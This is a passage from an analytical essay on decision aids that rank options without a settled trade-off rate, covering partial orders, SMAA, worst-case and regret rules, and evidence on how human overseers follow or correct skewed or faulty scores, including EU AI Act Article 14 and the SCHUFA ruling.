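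Some people also have good reasons for refusing to set a rate. Raz considers someone who is offered money to leave their spouse for a month. He argues that having that kind of relationship partly depends on judging companionship and money incommensurable. This doesn't make companionship worth more than any sum, since Raz doesn't think that people who choose the money act against reason. An aid that prompted users for a price would misrepresent the relationship. Some residents might have a similar relationship with a river, though few flood boards do.

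A choice between incommensurable options need not be damagingly arbitrary. Amartya Sen distinguished *optimising*, which requires an option at least as good as every other, from *maximising*, which requires only that no other option is better. If A and B are incommensurable, neither is optimal, but the board can justify choosing either of them. It can't justify choosing C, because a better option is available.

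### Reporting less than a full order

A decision aid can leave some pairs of options unranked. Outranking methods do this by testing separately whether A is at least as good as B and whether B is at least as good as A. Under the usual rule, as Susmaga, Szczęch and Brzezinski describe it in *VISTA*, the method calculates a number between 0 and 1 for each claim and compares it with a threshold. If only the first claim reaches the threshold, A is preferred, and if only the second does, B is preferred. If both do, the options count as equal, and if neither does, they are incomparable.

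In a simple version, the number is the share of the total weight given to criteria on which the first option is at least as good as the second. With equal weights, this share is 0.5 whether A is compared with B or B with A. If the threshold is 0.6, neither share reaches it, so A and B are incomparable, while both are preferred to C. If the analyst lowers the threshold to 0.5, both shares reach it and the method treats A and B as equal. Whether the result is a tie or a hard choice therefore depends on the threshold the analyst chose.

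Many methods do not distinguish incomparable options from equal ones. Susmaga and colleagues used eight multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) methods to compare a middling option with every possible alternative on two equally weighted criteria. Only one stage of ELECTRE III, an outranking method, classed any options as incomparable. ORESTE, another of the eight, rated two options as equal whenever neither dominated the other, however lopsided the trade-off. Some outranking methods that normally allow incomparability did not show it because there were only two options to compare.

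An aid can also keep the weighted sum and report every option that scores highest at some acceptable weight. If the flood board agrees only that the weight on homes lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the aid reports each option that comes first at some weight in that range.

| Weight on homes | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 70 | 40 | B |
| 0.6 | 68 | 68 | 40 | A and B |
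| 0.7 | 71 | 66 | 40 | A |

Both A and B remain possible winners, and the board can drop C without discussing the weights further. The scores change linearly between these rows, so this holds for every weight in the range.

*Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (SMAA) estimates how often, as a percentage, each option takes each place. Software draws thousands of sets of weights at random from the acceptable range and ranks the options with each set. On the flood list, if every weight on homes between 0.5 and 0.7 is equally likely, A comes first in half the draws, B comes first in the other half, and C is always last. SMAA also reports each option's *central weights*, the average of the weights that put it first. The central weight on homes is 0.65 for A and 0.55 for B. Members can then decide which of these better describes their priorities instead of producing a weight themselves.

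Another SMAA measure, the *confidence factor*, is the probability that an option comes first at its own central weights. It is 100% for both A and B if their scores are certain. If engineers are unsure how many homes A protects, A's confidence factor can fall, and the board can then see that facts are missing as well as that the weights are uncertain.

In *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026) ranked 100 invented candidates on three criteria, the third of which they had biased in favour of one group. The leading candidate came first under 41% of the sets of criterion weights they drew, and the next under 16%. When they gave more influence to sets of weights that represented both groups fairly near the top, the leader's share rose to 59%, although no candidate's scores had changed. The percentages therefore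 depend on how much each set of weights counts, which is a value judgement.

Some parts of a long ranking can be much more stable than others. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, ranked 30 universities with equal weights on eight measures, then tried two million other sets of weights. Only ten sets reproduced the whole ranking. But the original top five stayed the same in 69% of sets, and at least four of those universities remained in the top five in 98%. A decision aid could reasonably present these five as a leading group without numbering them.

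Pelegrina and Pelissari warn that turning the percentages back into a ranked list can place a dominated option above the one that dominates it. Ordering options by their average place avoids this error, because a dominated option ranks below the one that dominates it in every draw. However, this method is a Borda count with each draw as a ballot, so adding a copy of an option can change the averages. A and B tie at an average place of 1.5. After a contractor submits a slightly worse copy of B, scoring 59 on homes and 79 on habitat, A's average place worsens to 1.9 while B's stays at 1.5.

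### Choosing for the worst case

If the board must choose before it can narrow the range, it can look for an option that does reasonably well at every acceptable weight. *Worst-case choice*, the robust method in the hospital study, picks the option with the highest minimum score. *Regret-based choice* compares each option with the best one available at the same weight and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

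Suppose the engineers add project F, which scores 69 on homes and 66 on habitat.

| Project | Score at weight 0.5 | Score at weight 0.7 | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 71 | 65 | 5 |
| B | 70 | 66 | 66 | 5 |
| F | 67.5 | 68.1 | 67.5 | 2.9 |

F is the best choice by both rules even though it doesn't come first at any weight. A list of possible winners would leave it out, and it would come first in 0% of SMAA draws. A board that can't settle its trade-off rate might well want F, so the aid shouldn't delete such options before anyone sees them.

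The result of worst-case choice can depend on where each scale puts its zero, because the rule compares totals calculated with different weights. If the homes scale started at 500 homes, with each home still worth the same number of points, the lowest scores would be 36 for A, 31 for B and 33.1 for F, and A would then win. Regret doesn't have this problem because it uses only differences between scores at the same weight, but its result can depend on which options are on the list. Adding a project that scores 50 on homes and 95 on habitat would raise A's largest regret to 7.5 and leave B's at 5, breaking their tie.

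These rules also suit uncertainty better than incommensurability. If one weight is correct but unknown, it makes sense to try to avoid a large mistake. But if 0.5 and 0.7 are both acceptable judgements, choosing A isn't a 5-point mistake, because the weight at which B leads by 5 isn't the only correct one. F may still be attractive as a compromise, but the board would need some other reason to prefer it.

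### Choosing anyway

The main drawback of a partial order is that it may not settle the decision. A board that must choose one project to build can't act on a result of "A or B". With more criteria and a wide range of weights, most of the options that aren't dominated may remain possible winners, in which case the aid does little more than remove the clearly worse options.

Whoever sets the range also has a lot of influence over the result. If the upper limit is 0.59 instead of 0.7, B always comes first. If the range is 0.5 to 0.8, A comes first in two thirds of the draws. The three members in the previous section gave homes weights of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.2. An analyst who treated every weight from 0.2 to 0.65 as equally likely would report that B comes first in 89% of draws, although two of the three members prefer A. A user could easily misread that figure as an 89% chance that B is the better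 project.

Users who need an answer may take the option at the top of the screen or the one with the slightly higher percentage. Chen and Jagadish, Pelegrina and Pelissari, and Susmaga and colleagues tested their methods on data rather than with people making decisions. Their results therefore can't show whether a board that sees two possible winners would discuss its priorities or ignore the warning.

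Villiger describes two ways to choose between options on a par, both taken from Chang. A person can *drift* into one option without endorsing it, or *commit* to it by making one of its features their own reason for choosing it. Someone torn between medicine and philosophy might decide to become a person who takes responsibility for others' wellbeing, and choose medicine for that reason. Villiger thinks a language model can help by asking questions or suggesting reasons, as long as the person examines a reason and adopts it. Accepting the model's recommendation without doing so wouldn't count as committing. Wang doubts that an AI agent could commit on its own, because no known system revises its objectives as freely as people do. Wang also questions whether anyone should want a system that did.

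Repeated choices between incommensurable options can also leave the board with a worse project than it started with, even if each choice is permissible. Suppose the board picks B, and a contractor then offers to replace it with a version of A that scores one point less on both criteria. Neither option is better across the whole range of weights, so the board may switch. The contractor then offers a version of B that is also one point worse on both criteria, and the board may switch again, ending up with a worse version of the project it first chose. The philosopher John Broome argues that choosing B over A also means choosing it over anything worse than A, so the board should have refused the first switch unless it had changed its mind about A and B. An aid can help the board follow this rule by keeping rejected and abandoned projects on file and comparing every new offer with them.

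## Human oversight that relies on scores

A person usually has to approve an aid's ranking before anyone acts on it, and many organisations count on that person to catch a bad one. The argument against relying on this safeguard has four steps:

1. The overseer sees a list of options in order.
2. The list hides the ranges, the weights and any options that somebody left out.
3. A distorted list looks as orderly as a sound one.
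4. Approving the top option therefore doesn't check the values that put it there.

The flood board could receive either of these lists for the same four projects, with scores out of 100.

| Place | Fixed scales | Scales set by the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, 70 | A, 81 |
| 2 | A, 65 | B, 75 |
| 3 | C, 40 | C, 25 |
| 4 | D, 20 | D, 0 |

Both lists use equal weights, but on the second, D's poor habitat score has changed the trade-off rate and put A first, as in the earlier example of rank reversal. The leader is 5 points ahead on the first list and about 6 ahead on the second, so the board has no reason to suspect the second list. If staff delete D after the calculation, the board can't see the cause either.

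Each step has exceptions. Some overseers see far more than a list. For example, anyone can look up the weights in the American lung score. Weights alone wouldn't help the flood board, because both lists use the same weights. But a decision aid could also show the ranges or the trade-off rate.

A member who could see the criterion scores would notice some distortions, such as an aid ranking D above A even though D is worse on both criteria. The member could not spot a wrong trade-off rate this way, because neither A nor B dominates the other, so either order looks reasonable.

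The conclusion applies to a member who reads the list and agrees with it, but not to one who checks the values directly by asking herself whether 200 more homes are worth losing 30 habitat points, as ranking A above B implies.

Defenders of human oversight reply that experts bring information the score lacks, such as what they learned on a site visit. That information should help when the score is based on wrong facts. It is less clear whether it helps when the weights are wrong, and most research has not tested that.

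### When people follow a skewed recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) ran a résumé-screening experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, with 528 people from an online panel. Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés for a job and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and other participants had rated these four candidates' work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was unqualified. The researchers discarded any trial in which the participant picked the unqualified candidate, so in every remaining trial the participant had chosen two people from one group and one from the other.

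After a first round without advice, participants saw simulated AI recommendations. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | Share that favoured White candidates | How often participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately skewed towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately skewed against them | 26% | 25% |
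| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants had no overall racial preference in these jobs when they worked alone, but they closely reproduced any preference in the AI's recommendations. When the AI recommended no White candidates for well-paid jobs, even participants who called the recommendations poor quality were about 45% less likely to favour White candidates than without advice.

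Participants had little chance to detect the skew. Each completed only four rounds, and a single list that recommends two White candidates could easily come from a fair system. The skew becomes obvious only across many lists, which one reviewer may never see together.

In the experiment, people adopted a preference that they didn't show without the advice. None of the four candidates was clearly better, so the advice didn't involve a wrong prediction, and following it didn't mean choosing a worse candidate. People might have resisted advice that required them to give up something they cared about.

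Professionals don't always follow scores closely. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. Other studies in the review found frequent overrides. In one laboratory experiment, algorithmic advice changed only 7% of participants' predictions.

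Overriding a score doesn't necessarily improve a decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who seemed to make more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations made worse hires on average. Some of those managers may have wanted qualities that the study's measure of a good hire left out.

Override rates don't show whether people disagree with a score because of facts or values. A judge who releases a defendant with a high risk score may doubt the prediction, or may accept it and think the risk doesn't justify detention. Agreement rates are also hard to interpret. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports that AI triage recommendations matched expert nurses' assessments 76 to 92% of the time. The nurses may have deferred to the recommendations if they had already seen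 them, and even if they hadn't, some matches could be mistakes that both the nurses and the AI made.

### When people correct a wrong score

The best evidence that people can correct faulty scores comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county's child-welfare hotline staff began using a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to investigate. They needed a supervisor's approval to turn away the cases with the highest predicted risk of a child being removed from home. The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some inputs, often recording them as zero.

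In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated received services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

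Staff also resisted some false alarms. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had flagged by mistake. However, at lower scores they corrected overestimates much less clearly than underestimates.

Staff did take the tool into account. Before it arrived, they had investigated 58% of the cases it would have flagged, and afterwards they investigated 71%. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff used the score without depending on it. Staff heard the calls and could open the original records, which were correct even when the score's inputs were wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The researchers couldn't vary these conditions to find out which mattered.

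Such evidence is rare because researchers can't ethically create it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) explains that in the most direct test, researchers would show reviewers better scores for some people and worse scores for others, knowingly disadvantaging those with worse scores. In Allegheny County, the fault had accidentally caused reviewers to see better scores for some people and worse scores for others.

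Recruiters can also improve on a ranking. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform, using a measure of gender fairness on which higher scores are better. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699. Candidates recruiters selected from those recommendations scored 0.791, and candidates they found by searching manually scored 0.813. These recruiters could search beyond the list, while the résumé-screening participants had to choose from five people in four minutes. This may be one reason the recruiters reduced a skew that the participants copied.

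AI can also give reviewers better information. *Better Together* (2025) describes two experiments in which finalists passed recruiters' final interviews at a rate about 20 percentage points higher when they were chosen with information from AI interviews instead of résumés alone. An overseer who ignored AI-provided information entirely would lose such benefits.

The table sorts the main studies by the kind of mistake they could detect.

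| Setting | What the researchers measured | Kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Child-welfare hotline | Responses to miscalculated risk scores | Wrong prediction |
| Courts | Errors about reoffending, with and without a risk tool | Wrong prediction |
| Service-sector hiring | How well hires turned out after managers made exceptions | Wrong prediction |
| Résumé screening | Adoption of a racial preference among similar candidates | Skewed preference, with no trade-off |
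| Recruitment platform | Gender fairness of the candidates selected | Skewed selection, of unknown cause |

None of these studies gave people accurate facts with a ranking based on a trade-off rate they would reject. Researchers could test this directly by asking flood board members for their own rates, then showing them correct scores for A and B with a ranking based on a very different rate. The hotline results are only weak evidence about how members would respond, because hotline staff could find the correct facts in a database, while board members could not look up a correct weight for habitat.

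### How the display affects the overseer

Scores can be accurate on average and still put options in the wrong order. Suppose a panel of experts rates two research proposals 7.0 and 7.2, and a model rates them 7.2 and 7.0. Each of the model's scores is off by only 0.2, but the model ranks the wrong proposal first. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports that AI judges of research proposals could match a human panel's average scores on a criterion and still fail to preserve the panel's order. GPT-4.1 came closest to the panel overall, but a clear gap remained, particularly in the order. Organisations that validate a model by its average error can therefore miss faults in its ranking.

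Showing only ranks hides how close the options are, while showing exact totals can make small differences look meaningful. A board that sees 81.25 and 75.00 may assume someone measured the projects to two decimal places, although the decimals come only from the normalisation. Predicted scores can also look more precise than they are, because two equally reasonable models can give the same person different scores.

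Converting scores into categories can hide a value judgement. The system in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* predicts an emergency patient's risk of needing critical care, surgery or admission, then uses thresholds to convert these probabilities into five levels of urgency. Nurses see the recommended level with an explanation of what influenced it, and can choose a different one. The explanation could help a nurse notice that the software has misread a patient's blood pressure, but she couldn't use it to judge whether the thresholds strike the right balance between false alarms and missed emergencies.

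Explanations may also discourage people from checking the facts. The hotline tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying its inputs might have helped staff find the fault, or led them to trust the summary and stop looking at the original records. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends experiments that compare people working alone, people who see a prediction, and people who also see reasons linked to evidence. It also recommends measuring whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups of applicants than for others.

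Shortlists limit what an override can achieve. Suppose the flood board's aid gives both criteria equal weight and shows only the top two of projects A, B and F. B scores 70 and F, the compromise project from the previous section, scores 67.5, so the list leaves out A. A member whose own weight on homes is 0.7 would rank A first and F second. She rejects B, the aid's top-ranked project, and picks F. The record shows a human override, although the shortlist kept her from choosing A.

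*Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a hiring prototype that makes some of this uncertainty visible. When recruiters switch on its "humble" mode, it orders candidates by the average of their possible ranks. A second table shows candidates whose position is especially uncertain, and recruiters can choose how many to see. This could bring back someone an ordinary shortlist would leave out. But if the software considers only uncertainty about candidates' abilities, a wrong weight can still give a candidate a low rank with little apparent uncertainty.

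### An assistant with different preferences

An assistant with the wrong preferences can sometimes help. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) study this in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, using a mathematical model in which an assistant makes a shortlist and a person chooses from it. The person has a true ranking of the options but sometimes misjudges it.

In the paper's example, Alice is choosing among three routes. On her own, she picks the best route 90% of the time and mistakes the second best for it 10% of the time. She never confuses the best with the worst, so if a map service shows her only those two, she always picks the best. The service ranks the second-best and worst routes in the opposite order from Alice, but it removes the one she might have chosen by mistake.

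Song and colleagues prove that if only one option has value to the person, the most helpful assistant ranks that option first and the others in the reverse of the person's own order. The least helpful assistant ranks the valuable option last and the others in the person's order. More generally, an assistant that swaps the person's favourite with a worse option always makes the person worse off. Swapping two lower options can help if the person judges their own preferences fairly accurately and values another option far more than either, but it tends to hurt people who often misjudge their preferences.

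The designer therefore needs to know which option the person values most, but a flood board uses an aid because it doesn't yet know this. A shared assistant also can't suit everyone. If 99% of users have one order of preference and 1% have a completely different one, the assistant that maximises average benefit serves the majority and can leave the minority worse off than they would be without it. The researchers show that adding some randomness to the shortlist can make everyone better off than they would be without the assistant, because minority users occasionally see an option they want and the others can usually ignore it.

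In the model, the shortlist changes which options people see but not how they judge them. The résumé experiment gives reason to doubt this assumption, because its participants could see all the candidates and still favoured those the AI recommended. If the map service labelled the worst route "recommended", Alice might sometimes take it.

### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the current text of Article 14, as published by the European Commission, providers must enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

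These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the Annex III uses include employment, education and credit assessment, and their original date was 2 August 2026. Systems on the market before the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

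Article 14 doesn't mention weights, ranges or excluded options. A regulator could argue that nobody can interpret a ranking correctly without them, but a provider could argue that a clear user manual and an override button are enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on providers, because the causes of automation bias include a system's design and the context in which people use it. An employer who gives a recruiter four minutes per list may do more to cause automation bias than the company that wrote the software. The paper also finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce.

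TechDispatch (2025), a European data-protection briefing, lists mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that human operators have the authority to decide, that they have suitable ways to override the system, and that a process with a human supervisor is not automated decision-making.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a German credit-scoring company's argument that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The company, SCHUFA, had given a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

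European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself such a decision when the scoring company's client "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every loan application with too low a score. The judges also worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the scoring company wouldn't have to explain how it calculated the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally didn't know.

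A company may therefore produce such scores only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. It must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved. The ruling doesn't set a percentage at which reliance counts as strong, so it's unclear how it would apply to a decision maker who follows a score 70% of the time. Override rates are still legally relevant, because if a reviewer almost never departs from a score, the score itself may count as the decision. The rule covers decisions about individual people, so it would apply to a ranking of job applicants but not to one of flood projects.

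### Checks an overseer can run

An overseer who can rerun the aid can test the ranking instead of judging it by its appearance. She should first run the same list twice, because some models give different answers to identical requests. She can then try five changes.

| Check | Fault it can reveal | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy of the leader | Scores that depend on the total of all options, or votes split between copies | Scales set by the best and worst options, because a copy leaves both unchanged |
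| Remove each losing option in turn | Scales or comparisons that depend on a loser | Two losers at the same extreme, because removing one leaves the other |
| Change the order in which the aid receives the options | Position effects | Any bias that is the same in every order |
| Insert a dominated option | Failure to rank it below the option that dominates it, or a decoy effect on the others | Wrong trade-offs between options that don't dominate each other |
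| Vary the weights | A winner that depends on a small change in priorities | Wrong value curves, missing criteria and options left off the list |

On the distorted flood list, adding a copy of A changes nothing, but removing D puts B back in first place. The choice of dominated option also matters, because a slightly worse copy of B wouldn't change any min-max scale. The overseer should try one dominated option that is close to the leader and one that is very poor on some criterion. She should also remove unavailable options. Valkanova and Yordanov describe "phantom" decoys, which are better options that are unavailable but can still draw choices towards similar options that remain. A job applicant who has withdrawn could have this effect if their name stays on the list.

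When a language model judges chatbots' answers, the order in which it sees them can change which chatbot ranks first. *OSCAR* (2026) analyses such judgements on a public test. The chatbot claude-v1 ranked first before a correction for answer position, but GPT-4 ranked first after it, which agreed with 1,689 human votes.

The first four checks work even if the overseer can't see the formula. If the aid has no formula, she can vary the weights by stating different priorities in the prompt and seeing whether the ranking changes. If the provider supplies only a finished list, she can't run any of these checks. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require providers to let overseers rerun a system with changed inputs, so a buyer may need to ask for this in the contract.

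Large organisations also have to choose which decisions to check. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested software that estimates the bias in each hiring decision and puts the worst cases first. Reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the harmed candidates, while reviewing 5% at random found 6%. This ranking can reveal only the kind of harm its designers chose to measure, so reviewers should still sample some of the lower-ranked decisions.

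An aid can pass all five checks and still encode the wrong values. The flood formula with fixed scales and a weight of 0.95 on habitat would pass the first four. Its ranking also looks unusually robust, because B stays first until the overseer cuts that weight to 0.4. The fault becomes obvious only when she converts the weight into a trade-off rate and finds that the formula would give up 190 homes for one habitat point. She has to ask the board's members whether they accept that, preferably before they see which project came first.
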